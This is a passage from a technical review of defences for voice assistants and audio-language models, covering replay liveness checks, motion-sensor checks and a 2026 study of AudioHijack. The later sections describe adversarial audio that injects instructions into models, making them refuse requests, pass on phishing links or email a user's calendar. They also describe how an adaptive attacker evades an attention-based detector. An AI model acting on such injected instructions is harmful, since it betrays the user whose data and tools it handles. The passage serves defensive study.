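The published steps take this standard deviation without first taking logarithms. If two microphones record magnitudes of 10 and 12 at one frequency and 100 and 120 at another, the ratio is the same, but the standard deviation is ten times as large at the second frequency. The fingerprint therefore still depends partly on how loud each frequency is, as Void's features do, although the theory removes this dependence. As a result, equalisation can change the fingerprint.

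ArrayID adds 30 numbers describing the spectrum below 1 kHz, plus linear-prediction features from the microphone nearest the source and the one opposite it. A small neural network then classifies the sound as a live voice or a loudspeaker. On a desktop computer, the whole process took 0.12 seconds for six microphones and 0.38 seconds for eight.

Meng and colleagues tested ArrayID on two development boards about the size of a smart speaker. Twenty people spoke 20 commands from 0.6 to 2.4 metres away. The researchers then replayed the commands from the same positions through 14 devices, including phones, tablets and smart speakers. ArrayID classified 99.84% of the 32,780 samples correctly. It accepted 13 of 22,539 replays and blocked 40 of 10,241 genuine commands. At that rate, an owner who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly blocked about every 13 days.

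Meng and colleagues also rebuilt Void and CaField, a detector that compares the signals from two microphones. They tested both, along with ArrayID, on their own recordings and on 12,023 recordings from ReMASC, a public collection made indoors, outdoors and in vehicles.

| Detector | Microphones used | Accuracy on their own recordings | Accuracy on ReMASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrayID | Whole array | 99.84% | 97.78% |
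| Void | One | 98.81% | 84.37% |
| CaField | Two | 77.99% | 82.44% |

On the recordings made for the ArrayID study, Void was almost as accurate as ArrayID despite using only one microphone. On ReMASC, Void was wrong 15.6% of the time and ArrayID 2.2%. Both error rates were about 13 times as high as on the first recordings, so ArrayID did better on ReMASC because its error rate was already much lower. The comparison is unfair to CaField, which was designed for a phone held close to the face.

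### New people, rooms and loudspeakers

The 99.84% accuracy comes from a test in which half of each person's samples were in the training data. When Meng and colleagues tested the system on people left out of training, average accuracy fell to 92.97%. It was above 95% for 11 of the 20 people but only 74.53% for one. Meng and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were blocked live commands and how many were missed attacks. If the error rate is the same for both, a new owner who gives 20 commands a day would have one or two blocked.

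Training on the owner's voice largely solves this. ArrayID was 99.14% accurate when a tenth of the samples were used for training, about 51 genuine commands per person. Recording that many takes less than three minutes. However, the training samples also included replays of the same person's voice, which an owner is unlikely to provide. When trained with only genuine samples from the new person and replays of other people, ArrayID caught 99.68% of attacks, but Meng and colleagues do not report how many genuine commands it blocked.

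ArrayID was still 99.3% accurate on 3,870 samples recorded in a different room. The ten people in this test had probably taken part in the original recordings, since accuracy was much lower for new speakers. Walking while speaking reduced accuracy only to 98.2%, as the theory of the circular array suggests. Noise had a larger effect. ArrayID was trained on recordings made at a background level of 30 decibels, and its accuracy fell from 98.8% with white noise at 45 decibels to 86.3% at 65 decibels.

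Meng and colleagues did not test new loudspeakers separately from new voices. For at least two of the 20 people, leaving the person out of training also left out the loudspeakers, which were used for nobody else. The results therefore do not show how many of the errors came from the loudspeaker and how many from the voice. Meng and colleagues also report results for each of the 14 devices, but ArrayID had trained on all of them. With a tenth of the samples in training, it missed 4.14% of replays through an Ultimate Ears Megaboom and none through five other devices. Void's results suggest that ArrayID could miss considerably more replays through a loudspeaker it had not trained on.

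Meng and colleagues tested a more careful form of equalisation, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020. The attacker measures how a particular loudspeaker alters each frequency, then corrects the recording in advance so that a single microphone receives nearly the original spectrum. ArrayID detected every sample from an Amazon Echo Plus, 97.29% from a Xiaomi phone and 92.74% from an iPad. Comparing microphones evidently helps, although the attacker had corrected the sound for only one microphone and had not adapted the attack to ArrayID. Meng and colleagues do not report Void's results on these samples.

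### VoShield and the movement of the mouth

A person's mouth opens and closes during speech, while a loudspeaker's opening stays the same size. *VoShield* (Yang, Cui and Zheng, 2023) uses this difference to check whether a voice is live. A larger opening sends sound forward in a narrower beam, especially at high frequencies, so the strength of the sound in each direction changes slightly as the mouth changes shape.

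VoShield computes the ratio of the power at two microphones for each frequency, in 50-millisecond windows. Talking louder raises both powers by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. When the sound comes from a loudspeaker, the ratio at each frequency stays fairly constant, so plotting the ratios over time produces horizontal stripes, whereas a live voice produces an irregular pattern. A neural network checks for the stripes in four pairs of microphones.

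In tests with 12 people and four loudspeakers, VoShield was right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 86.2% for people left out of training, but rose to 90.1% once each had provided two minutes of speech. It also fell with distance, from 98.9% at half a metre to 89.1% at 4 metres, because sound from farther away reaches the microphones from almost the same angle.

An attacker could shake or move the loudspeaker to imitate the way a mouth changes, and Yang and colleagues concede that VoShield would not stop this. They consider it unlikely because somebody would have to be in the room. They also criticise ArrayID for needing a circular array with many microphones and for taking some of its features directly from the sound, where an attacker can alter them. VoShield avoids both problems but performs worse on new people.

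### Re-tests in 2025

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AuthGlass*, tested Void, CaField, VoShield and four other existing detectors on a pair of smart glasses with 16 microphones. Forty-two people wore the glasses and spoke a total of 3,780 short commands. The researchers then put the glasses on a mannequin and replayed every command through its mouth and through a high-quality loudspeaker in six positions around it. They trained each detector on one of these seven set-ups and tested it on the others.

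All seven detectors lost accuracy when tested on a set-up they had not been trained on. Void and a similar single-microphone method lost the most, and detectors that compare microphones lost less. Xu and colleagues conclude that Void had learned the sound of a particular loudspeaker. That cannot be the whole explanation, because six of the seven set-ups used the same loudspeaker, and 30 of the 42 combinations of training and test changed only its position. Xu and colleagues had extended Void to use all the microphones, to make the comparison fairer, so it may have learned where the attacks came from. They did not test ArrayID.

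They were also presenting their own detector, AuthG-Live, which trains only on genuine speech. It stores the usual delays and energy differences between the microphones when the wearer talks, and rejects anything that does not fit that pattern. With the best choice of microphones, it was more than 96% accurate against every set-up. With a simulation of the five-microphone layout on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, it did no better than chance against the mannequin's mouth. An attacker would rarely be able to put the glasses on a mannequin, but the result shows how much such methods depend on where the microphones are. AuthG-Live also relies on the glasses staying in one position relative to the mouth, so its stored pattern would not work for someone talking from across the room.

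Detectors can also fail in surroundings they were not trained on. *Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection using an Adaptive Learnable Beamformer* (2025) presents a detector that learns how to combine several microphones. It reports that earlier detectors failed to generalise to environments left out of training, while the new one had much lower error rates there. This fits the results for Void on ASVspoof and ReMASC, and suggests that ArrayID's 99.3% in a second room is a favourable case.

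### Genuine speech that comes through a loudspeaker

Sometimes the owner wants the assistant to obey a voice from a loudspeaker. A relative on speakerphone may ask it to turn on the heating, or a person who cannot speak may use a device that talks for them. A perfect liveness check would block both commands because they come from loudspeakers. Better training cannot correct this, since the check has already classified the sounds correctly.

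None of Void, ArrayID or VoShield was tested on such speech. Ahmed and colleagues discuss loudspeaker sound in the home only as something to reject, such as a television programme that wakes the assistant. A liveness check is useful for that purpose even when nobody is attacking, and it could have stopped the 2017 Burger King advertisement from waking voice assistants.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that when Void rejects a command, the assistant should ask for further proof, such as a spoken password. A caller on speakerphone would have to say the password through the same loudspeaker, so Void would block that too unless the assistant turned Void off for the reply. Xu and colleagues propose a password typed on a paired phone, which avoids the problem if the owner has the phone at hand. A person who depends on a speech device would need a lasting exception, which an attacker might exploit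 by playing a recording of the device.

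## Checking voice commands with motion sensors

Void and ArrayID check a command using only its sound. Phones and smartwatches also contain an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement. Loud sounds nearby make it vibrate. Some detectors play a received command through a loudspeaker and record how the device shakes. Others sense the mouth or body of the person speaking.

### Vibrations from a replayed command

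*Defeating Hidden Audio Channel Attacks on Voice Assistants via Audio-Induced Surface Vibrations* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence against obfuscated commands, which people hear as noise. The device plays the command it received through its own loudspeaker, and a motion sensor records the vibration of the surface. A trained classifier then decides whether ordinary speech or an obfuscated command caused the vibration.

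Obfuscation works because a recogniser keeps only part of the information in a sound. For example, if it measures the total energy between 1,000 and 1,100 Hz but not how that energy is spread within the range, it cannot distinguish a tone at 1,030 Hz from an equally strong one at 1,080 Hz. An accelerometer that takes 200 samples a second can represent only frequencies up to 100 Hz. Higher frequencies fold down into that range, just as an ultrasonic carrier folds down to the line that MicGuard looks for. The first tone appears at 1,030 − 5·200 = 30 Hz and the second at 1,080 − 5·200 = 80 Hz, so the accelerometer can tell them apart.

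Folding also destroys information. Tones at 230, 370 and 1,170 Hz would all appear at 30 Hz too, so the classifier must rely on the overall pattern of the vibration. Wang, Anand and colleagues describe this pattern using statistics over time and frequency and spectral summaries commonly used for speech and music. They report 99.9% accuracy in telling obfuscated commands from normal ones.

An attacker who knows about the defence needs a sound that the recogniser accepts and that also shakes the device as speech does. This is harder than fooling the recogniser alone, but an attacker with the same model of phone could measure how it vibrates and allow for that when computing the sound. The check would probably accept a clear recording of the owner without any such preparation, because the recording contains ordinary speech and should shake the device as speech does.

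The playback takes as long as the command. If the assistant waits for the result, a three-second command is delayed by at least three seconds, and people nearby hear it repeated. If the assistant acts first, the check can warn the owner about a harmful command, such as one that opens a door, but can't prevent it. A cloud service could instead run the check with its own loudspeaker and sensor, so people nearby wouldn't hear the playback, but the delay would remain.

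### What a window or door does to speech

An attacker can also stay out of sight and play an audible command through a window or door. In *Defending against Thru-barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross-Domain Sensing on Phoneme Sounds* (2022), Shi, Zhao and colleagues placed a loudspeaker 10 centimetres from a glass window or a wooden door and tried to wake four devices 2 metres beyond it. At 75 decibels, every attempt woke the Google Home, the Amazon Echo and the MacBook Pro, and 13 of 20 woke the iPhone. At 65 decibels, the iPhone never responded, but the two smart speakers woke in 3 to 10 of every 10 attempts, depending on the voice and the barrier. An obfuscated "OK Google" played at 65 decibels woke the Google Home in 5 of 10 attempts through the glass and all 10 through the door.

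A barrier weakens high frequencies more than low ones. To measure this, Shi and colleagues played 63 phonemes, the separate sounds that make up speech, outside a glass window and recorded them on both sides. The glass greatly reduced everything above 500 Hz, so the sound that reached the room was mostly between 85 and 500 Hz.

The paper's theory is less clear than its measurement. Shi and colleagues model the loss with the same exponential formula that EarArray uses for air, with a coefficient α that depends on the barrier's material and the frequency. A larger α in this formula means a greater loss. But they quote values for glass of 0.10 at low frequencies and 0.02 at high ones, and say that a larger coefficient lets sound through more easily. The quoted values must therefore describe a different quantity from the formula's α.

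A detector that only checks the assistant's recording for missing high frequencies would confuse some sounds that came through the window with sounds spoken in the room, because some speech sounds have little high-frequency energy to begin with. The vowel in "cat", after passing through the window, had a spectrum much like that of a "v" spoken in the room.

### How a smartwatch reveals the barrier

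Shi and colleagues solve this with a smartwatch on the owner's wrist. When the assistant detects its wake word, it sends the watch a message over Wi-Fi, and both devices record the command. The message can arrive about 100 milliseconds late, so the program aligns the recordings by sliding one along the other until they match best. It then extracts the useful phonemes from each recording and sends both sets to the watch, which plays them one after the other through its loudspeaker while its accelerometer records the vibrations.

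The accelerometer responds weakly to sounds below 500 Hz and much better to those above 1,000 Hz, which the barrier has removed. It also adds random noise when it records low-frequency sound. A command spoken in the room therefore produces two similar vibration patterns, while a command from behind a window produces two patterns that are largely noise.

A simple model shows how this lowers the correlation between them. Suppose that both patterns contain the same speech vibration, with power S, and that each has independent noise with power N. Their correlation is

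r = S / (S + N)

If speech S is nine times noise N, r is 0.9. If a barrier removes 95% of S, r falls to about 0.31. The owner may be nearer to one device than the other, so the program scales each pattern by its highest value. This doesn't change r, because it scales speech and noise by the same factor. The program treats the command as an attack if r is below a threshold.

Before computing r, the program discards frequencies at or below 5 Hz. Arm movements fall mainly in that range, and the accelerometer is so sensitive there that even a faint attack could produce a strong signal.

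Some phonemes don't help show whether a sound came through a barrier. An "s" hardly moves the accelerometer even without a barrier, while the vowel in "father" can move it even after passing through one. Shi and colleagues kept 31 of the 37 phonemes most common in voice commands. They call the system training-free because it needs no recordings of the owner or of attacks, but the neural network that finds the phonemes was trained on speech from 630 people. The network was right 94% of the time on sounds played in the open and 91% on sounds from behind a barrier.

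### Results in four rooms

Shi and colleagues tested two watches in an apartment and three offices, with a phone in place of the voice assistant. Twenty people gave 3,600 genuine commands, and a loudspeaker behind a glass or wooden barrier played 38,400 attacks. The table gives the equal error rate for the finished system and for two simpler versions.

| Attack through the barrier | Comparing the sounds | Comparing vibrations, all phonemes | Comparing vibrations, chosen phonemes |
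|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's voice | 37.4% | 21% | 3.8% |
| Recording of the owner | 37.5% | 20.7% | 3.5% |
| Synthetic copy of the owner's voice | 37% | 20.5% | 3.9% |
| Obfuscated command | 35% | 23.1% | 6%, probably a misprint |

Switching from sound to vibration removed almost half of the errors in the first three rows, and choosing the phonemes removed most of the rest. The 6% error rate for obfuscated commands is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The paper gives an AUC of 1 for these commands, which would mean perfect separation. It also reports that choosing phonemes improved the rate by 22 percentage points, which would leave it at about 1%, and elsewhere puts the rate close to zero. Shi and colleagues attribute the good result to the wide frequency range of obfuscated commands, up to about 6 kHz, much of which a barrier removes. However, all 4,800 obfuscated samples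 came from only five commands.

At an error rate of 3.8%, an owner who gives 20 commands a day would have about five a week wrongly blocked. The rate stayed below 5% in every room. It was highest when the owner stood 3 metres from the assistant, because the assistant's recording of a distant voice is weak and noisy.

Detection depends on the barrier changing speech in the expected way. Shi and colleagues chose the phonemes using a glass window and a wooden door, and left out brick because they expected it to absorb too much sound for an attack to work. *BarrierBypass* reports that, at the best settings, commands played through a wall woke an Amazon Echo Dot 2 and gave it instructions in every trial, so the detection method needs to be tested with walls too.

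The system does not detect attacks from inside the room. If a television or a hacked laptop there plays a command, the sound crosses no barrier, and both recording devices pick it up clearly. Shi and colleagues therefore present the system as an addition to voice authentication. The system can also mistake an owner who calls to the assistant through a closed door for an attacker, because the assistant's microphone picks up the same muffled speech as in an attack.

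They do not report how long the check takes. The watch has to play two versions of the chosen phonemes, so the delay could be nearly twice the length of the command, plus the time for Wi-Fi and computation. As with the surface-vibration defence, the check can prevent a harmful action only if the assistant waits for the result.

### Sensing the wearer's body

A sensor that touches the user's body can check a command without playing it back. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (2017), by Feng, Fawaz and Shin, presents VAuth, which fits into glasses, earphones or a necklace. When the wearer talks, VAuth records the vibrations on the surface of the body and compares them with the signal from the assistant's microphone. The assistant carries out the command only if the two match.

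This method does not depend on how an attacker delivers the command. A replayed recording, an altered song, ultrasound or a laser can put words into the assistant's microphone, but none of them makes the wearer's body vibrate as it does during speech. VRIFLE could be an exception, because the wearer is talking while the ultrasound changes what the recogniser transcribes. The microphone signal still contains the wearer's voice, so it might match the motion sensor signal closely enough to pass the check.

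Shi and colleagues describe VAuth as highly accurate but object that people must wear an extra device in constant contact with the body. WearID, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, used the accelerometer in an ordinary smartwatch to pick up the owner's voice from the air. It worked only within 30 centimetres of the owner's mouth, so owners had to raise their wrist to their mouth for every command. The barrier system avoids this by replaying the command beside the sensor.

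BodyVoice is meant for augmented-reality headsets. It uses sound that travels through the wearer's body to check that the voice is theirs, so it cannot protect a smart speaker.

### Sensing the mouth with a phone

People form speech sounds in different parts of the mouth, whereas a loudspeaker sends them all from the same place. To detect this difference, VoiceLive measures how much earlier each phoneme reaches one of a phone's two microphones than the other. Making a sound's path to one microphone 1 centimetre longer delays its arrival there by about 29 millionths of a second, or between one and two samples at 48,000 samples a second. From across a room, the difference between the two paths would hardly change from one phoneme to the next. Even close up, moving the phone changes the arrival times, so the user has to hold it in a specific position.

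VoiceGesture looks for movement instead. Zhang, Tan and Yang, in *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough*, presented it in 2017 as a check for people who unlock a phone with a spoken passphrase. The phone plays a 20 kHz tone while the user speaks and records the reflections from the lips, jaw and tongue. Parts that move towards the microphone raise the frequency of the reflection, and parts that move away lower it. This is the Doppler effect, which also changes the pitch of a passing siren. Zhang and colleagues give the shift as proportional to

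(v·cos α / c)·f₀

where v is the speed of the moving part, α the angle of its movement from the direction of the microphone, c the speed of sound and f₀ the frequency of the tone. If a lip moves straight towards the phone at 0.1 metres per second, this comes to about 6 Hz. The true shift should be about twice as large, since the lip is moving both when the sound reaches it and when it sends the sound back.

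A loudspeaker's diaphragm only moves back and forth, so its reflections have a much simpler pattern than those from a mouth. VoiceGesture groups the frequency shifts in the reflections by size and strength, follows each group through the passphrase, and correlates the resulting curves with those the user recorded at enrolment. In tests with 21 people and three Samsung phone models, it had an equal error rate of around 1%.

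Zhang and colleagues also considered an attacker who plays the owner's passphrase from a distant loudspeaker while silently mouthing the words in front of the phone. To stop this, VoiceGesture has to detect differences in how two people's mouths move. The researchers cite average speed differences of 0.04 metres per second for the upper lip and 0.06 for the jaw, and argue that a high sampling rate lets the phone measure frequency shifts to within 1 Hz. But a phoneme lasting a quarter of a second limits the resolution to about 4 Hz, whatever the sampling rate. The lip difference changes the frequency of the reflected sound by about 5 Hz on the round trip, so a single phoneme gives weak evidence. A passphrase gives stronger evidence because it contains many phonemes.

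VoiceGesture works with the phone at the ear or in front of the mouth, but the pattern depends on the phone's position, so the user must hold it in the same place as during enrolment. The phone also has to play and record sound at 20 kHz. In the *Sirens' Whisper* tests, an iPhone 14 Pro filtered out sound near the upper limit of hearing, which would remove the reflections VoiceGesture needs.

### Where each check can run

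| System | Position of the user | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-vibration defence | Anywhere the assistant can pick up the command | A loudspeaker and a motion sensor on the same surface |
| Barrier detection | In the room with the assistant; accuracy falls slightly at 3 metres | A smartwatch with microphone, loudspeaker and accelerometer, on the same Wi-Fi network |
| VAuth | Wearing the sensor against the body | Adapted glasses, earphones or necklace |
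| WearID | Within 30 centimetres of the watch | A smartwatch with an accelerometer |
| VoiceLive | Phone in a fixed position close to the mouth | A phone with two microphones |
| VoiceGesture | Phone at the ear or in front of the mouth, as at enrolment | A phone that plays and records 20 kHz |
| BodyVoice | Wearing the headset | An augmented-reality headset that senses the voice through the body |

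VoiceLive and VoiceGesture suit a banking app that asks for a passphrase, because the user is already holding the phone. They cannot check a command spoken to a smart speaker from across the room. The surface-vibration defence does not have this distance limit, but Shi and colleagues note that mainstream voice assistants have no accelerometer, so a smart speaker would need new hardware or a cloud service.

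A watch or necklace works at a greater distance, but every user has to wear one. In Shi and colleagues' design, the assistant rejects all commands when the watch is absent. This protects an empty house, but the assistant also stops working when the watch's battery runs out, and a visitor without a watch would not be able to use it.

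## How defences performed against AudioHijack in 2026

The defences described so far were designed mainly for assistants that turn sound into text and then look up the action for that text. Newer assistants may use an audio-language model, a large language model that takes sound directly as input. Some of these models can call tools by writing a request in a set format, which other software carries out, for example by searching the web or sending an email.

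### What changes when the model can call tools

Some audio-language models convert sound into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, like the word pieces a language model reads. Others convert it into continuous numerical features, and a few do both. In each case, the sound joins the user's typed or spoken instructions in a single input, and the model has no firm boundary between a recording to analyse and an instruction to follow.

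Suppose a user uploads a meeting recording and asks for a summary. If somebody has tampered with the recording, the model may instead write a request to email the user's calendar to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask. A jailbreak, by contrast, usually comes from the user, trying to get harmful answers out of the model.

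A recogniser with fixed commands can trigger only the actions its designers listed, while a model with tools can fill in details such as an address and use the result of one call in the next.

### What AudioHijack does

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack of this kind that uses adversarial audio. A program alters an ordinary clip so that an audio-language model's answer contains words the attacker chose, and the model may then act on those words as if the user had asked it to. The clip contains no spoken command. The changes imitate reverberation, the echo a room adds to a sound.

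Chen and colleagues tested 13 models that anyone can download, with user instructions that had not been used to compute the changes to the audio. The attacks made models claim to hear nothing, refuse requests, state falsehoods, pass on phishing links, adopt a silly persona or misuse tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to alter the input.

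Three of the models could call tools. In the hardest test, the attack had to make them list the user's calendar and then email it. Voxtral-Mini did so in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Computing the changes requires a copy of the model, but companies often publish models closely related to the ones they sell. The researchers sent clips computed on local copies to one Microsoft agent and two Mistral agents. Tool misuse succeeded in 58% of trials on the Microsoft agent and in 65% and 41% on the Mistral agents. A new clip would probably do somewhat worse, because the researchers sent only clips that had already worked on a local model.

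### Ordinary sound, tested as files

People can hear a clip altered by AudioHijack, including its echo, but are meant to take it for an ordinary recording. The attack does not use an ultrasonic carrier or exploit a microphone flaw, though press reports suggested ultrasound by calling it inaudible. Futurism wrote of "inaudible sounds" in a video or podcast, and the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, in *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, wrote of malicious frequencies that the human ear cannot register.

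Nobody has measured how often listeners would notice the changes. The study used computed measures of sound quality instead of listeners. By these measures, the changes were on average at least 28.6 decibels weaker than the clip, or about one seven-hundredth of its power. But the researchers added reverberation to each original before comparing it with the altered clip, so the difference from the untouched original would be larger.

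Futurism also raised the possibility that a background video could take over a smart speaker. Chen and colleagues reported no loudspeaker tests and left real devices to future work. They gave models the clips as files or through programming interfaces. Altered songs in earlier studies often failed when a loudspeaker played them across a room, and a real room would add its own echo to the one AudioHijack computes. Uncertainty about loudspeaker playback does not affect a tampered podcast or meeting recording that reaches the model as a file.

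*Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, repeats the word "inaudible" and classifies the work as an incident that caused direct harm, although it describes a research demonstration.

### Warning the model and asking it to check itself

The simplest defence that Chen and colleagues tried was adding a warning to the model's prompt. They described the attack, gave one normal and one hijacked exchange as examples, and told the model to ignore injected instructions. On Voxtral-Mini, the warning lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviours, and by more for false refusals and phishing links.

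The warning adds text to an input in which the altered audio already outweighs the text. The researchers had computed each clip against 100 different instructions so that it would work whatever the user said, and this seems to have made it work despite the warning too. The clip also contains no spoken instruction that the model could recognise and ignore.

The second defence asked the model to compare its answer with the user's instruction and report any sign of an injected command. It caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal exchanges, so somebody who makes 20 requests a day would get a false alarm on most days. It did better on openly malicious answers, but missed nearly all the attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim to hear nothing, because those answers look like ordinary failures. The check must also finish before any other software carries out a tool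 call.

Rzeczpospolita reported that prompt warnings and checks of the user's intent both reduced the attack's success by only about 7%. That figure matches the result for the warnings, but the intent checks were tested separately, using a different measure.

### Masking part of the audio

Adversarial audio is often fragile, so hiding part of it may change the model's answer more than hiding part of a normal recording would. Chen and colleagues masked some of the audio tokens and compared the model's scores for possible next words with and without the mask. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the difference is

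D = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)·ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose only two next words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If masking changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, D is about 0.02. If it changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, D is about 0.54.

The detector's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, and its equal error rate between 21% and 36%, depending on how much audio was masked. Masking less audio worked better, but even the best setting would block about four of 20 genuine requests a day and let through one attack in five. Chen and colleagues explain that the model's confidence in the altered audio is so high that masking has less effect on its answer, which weakens the signal the detector uses.

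### Why the WaveGuard test is hard to interpret

The researchers also adapted WaveGuard, using four of its five transformations: quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. All four had an AUC below 0.6, little better than chance.

WaveGuard's original test measures the character error rate between a recogniser's transcripts before and after a transformation. This works because clear speech has one correct transcript, but an audio-language model can answer the same question correctly in many ways. If it answers "Spanish" before the transformation and "It is Spanish" after, the edit distance is 6 and the longer answer has 13 characters, so the error rate is 0.46. WaveGuard's threshold for quantisation on the DeepSpeech recogniser was 0.44, so the test would report an attack even though both answers are right.

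Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the error rate with the difference in next-word scores that they had used for masking. These scores can shift even when the answer stays the same, and the researchers call them unstable for detection. The researchers also suggest that the transformations failed to remove the reverberation-like changes. Either problem could explain the low AUC. They do not report how often the attack still succeeded after each transformation, which would help to tell the two apart.

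This adaptation of WaveGuard failed, but that does not mean AudioHijack still works after the audio is altered. The test left out mel inversion, one of the two transformations that adaptive attackers had found hardest to overcome in the original WaveGuard study. Chen and colleagues also did not try comparing tool calls before and after a transformation. This could help a defender detect an attack, since a genuine request to download a file should not disappear when the sampling rate falls.

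Running the original WaveGuard with a separate speech recogniser would probably not help. The attacker computed the changes for a different model, so the recogniser would most likely transcribe the clip's ordinary words correctly before and after WaveGuard transforms the audio, and WaveGuard would accept the clip.

### Measuring the model's attention

The most successful detector examined the audio-language model's attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token influences the next one. Many units called attention heads, arranged in layers, each compute their own weights. Chen and colleagues noticed that a successful attack draws attention towards the audio and away from the user's instruction.

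For each head, the detector subtracts the attention on the user's instruction from the attention on the audio. Here is an invented example with three heads, where the rest of each head's attention goes to other parts of the input.

| Head | Normal recording | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 | 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.00 |

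A real model has far more heads, so the detector uses principal component analysis to reduce the differences to the few combinations that vary most between recordings. A support vector machine then draws a straight boundary between normal recordings and attacks. The detector achieved a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93.

The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker. When AudioHijack computes its changes, it requires the model's attention to the audio to reach a minimum level, and the adaptive version lowered that minimum. The attack's success rate fell by at most 0.10, while the detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69.

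The attacker benefits from accepting a lower success rate in exchange for being detected less often. Suppose that the original attack works 90% of the time and that success and detection are independent. With a recall of 0.93, about 6% of attempts succeed unnoticed (0.90 × 0.07). If the success rate falls to 80% and recall to 0.69, about 25% do (0.80 × 0.31).

The lower precision suggests that the true result could be worse. In the first test, the detector raised 0.93 × (1/0.98 − 1), or about 0.019, false alarms for each attack in the test. If the boundary and the normal recordings had stayed the same, the lower recall alone would have reduced precision only to

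0.69 / (0.69 + 0.019) ≈ 0.97

Something else must therefore have changed to produce the reported 0.90. Most likely, the researchers retrained the boundary with the new attacks included. A detector trained only on the original attack might miss more than 31% of the adapted ones.

An attacker could also drop the attention requirement. Doing so reduced success by 0.01 to 0.14 in a separate experiment on Voxtral-Mini. Attention to the audio still rose as the program computed the changes, so the detector might still find some trace, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing it on these clips. They also did not let the attacker include the detector in the computation, whereas VRIFLE's designers had included LipRead's features in theirs.

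This detector requires access to the model's attention weights. The company running the model has that access, but developers who use the model through a commercial interface normally receive only its answers.

### What nonlinearity detectors and liveness checks would probably do

Chen and colleagues did not test a nonlinearity detector or a liveness check, so these predictions are based only on how the two kinds of defence work.

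A nonlinearity detector such as LipRead would almost certainly accept an AudioHijack clip, whether it arrived as a file or through an ordinary loudspeaker, because the attack, like an altered song, uses no ultrasound. MicGuard checks for more general disorder in the spectrum, and its result is harder to predict. Its baseline for normal audio comes from speech, so it might flag even unaltered music.

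A liveness check is of little use on an uploaded file, since the user already knows that the file is a recording. If the assistant checked only the user's spoken request, it would correctly detect a live person, and the altered file would still reach the model.

The check could be more useful if a television or laptop played the clip near a smart speaker. Void or ArrayID might recognise that the sound came from a loudspeaker, unless the user's live voice covered it. But users sometimes want the assistant to listen to a loudspeaker, such as when they ask it to name a song. A designer could let the model hear such sound but block tool calls while it is present. This would protect the user's email and files, but the attack could still make the model say false things or refuse requests.

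Nonlinearity detectors remain relevant when an attacker uses ultrasound to reach a language model. *Sirens' Whisper* describes an attack that sends jailbreak prompts this way, and notes that filters that judge a prompt's text leave the hidden channel open. The same channel could carry other malicious instructions.

### Separating the user's voice from another one

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for tool-using models against a different threat, in which an attacker's spoken instruction overlaps with the user's speech. Their defence, CADV, uses a neural network to separate the main voice from the rest of the recording. It blocks the request only if the remaining audio is loud enough, appears to come from a different speaker, and yields a meaningful transcript. It needs no earlier recording of the user.

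The table gives the average attack success rates across 11 models, before and after adding CADV, for six of the ten attacks tested.

| Attack | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency command | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |

CADV lowered the success rate of every attack, but a third of the DolphinAttack attempts still succeeded. On one model, it worked better than two defences that only changed the prompt, which is consistent with the warning's weak performance against AudioHijack.

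Attack success rates alone can make a poor model look safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 27% of the injected instructions, but it completed only 42% of users' tasks without an attack. Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the injected instructions and completed 93% of the normal tasks. A defence that made a model worse at understanding speech could therefore appear to protect it.

CADV's false-alarm rate depended on the background noise. It blocked at most 1.5% of genuine instructions when the noise came from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in cafeteria noise and 35% when several people were talking in a meeting room. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspect request, and acknowledge that this would still be a burden.

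The CADV paper discusses AudioHijack but does not test CADV on it. CADV would probably miss the attack, because the changes to the clip form neither a second voice nor a transcript. It might raise an alarm on a meeting recording, but only because several people were talking.

### Guards against jailbreaks, and the companies' responses

Most defences for audio-language models address jailbreaks, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026). Some change the model's internal processing, while others filter the audio before it reaches the language model.

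*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares two defences on ten openly available models. A defensive prompt reduced the success rate of one attack, which alters the sound of a harmful request, only from 45.8% to 44.1%. A guard called VoiceShield reduced it to 9.8%. Both defences also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising the refusal rate from 17.1% to 30.7% with the guard and 46.1% with the prompt.

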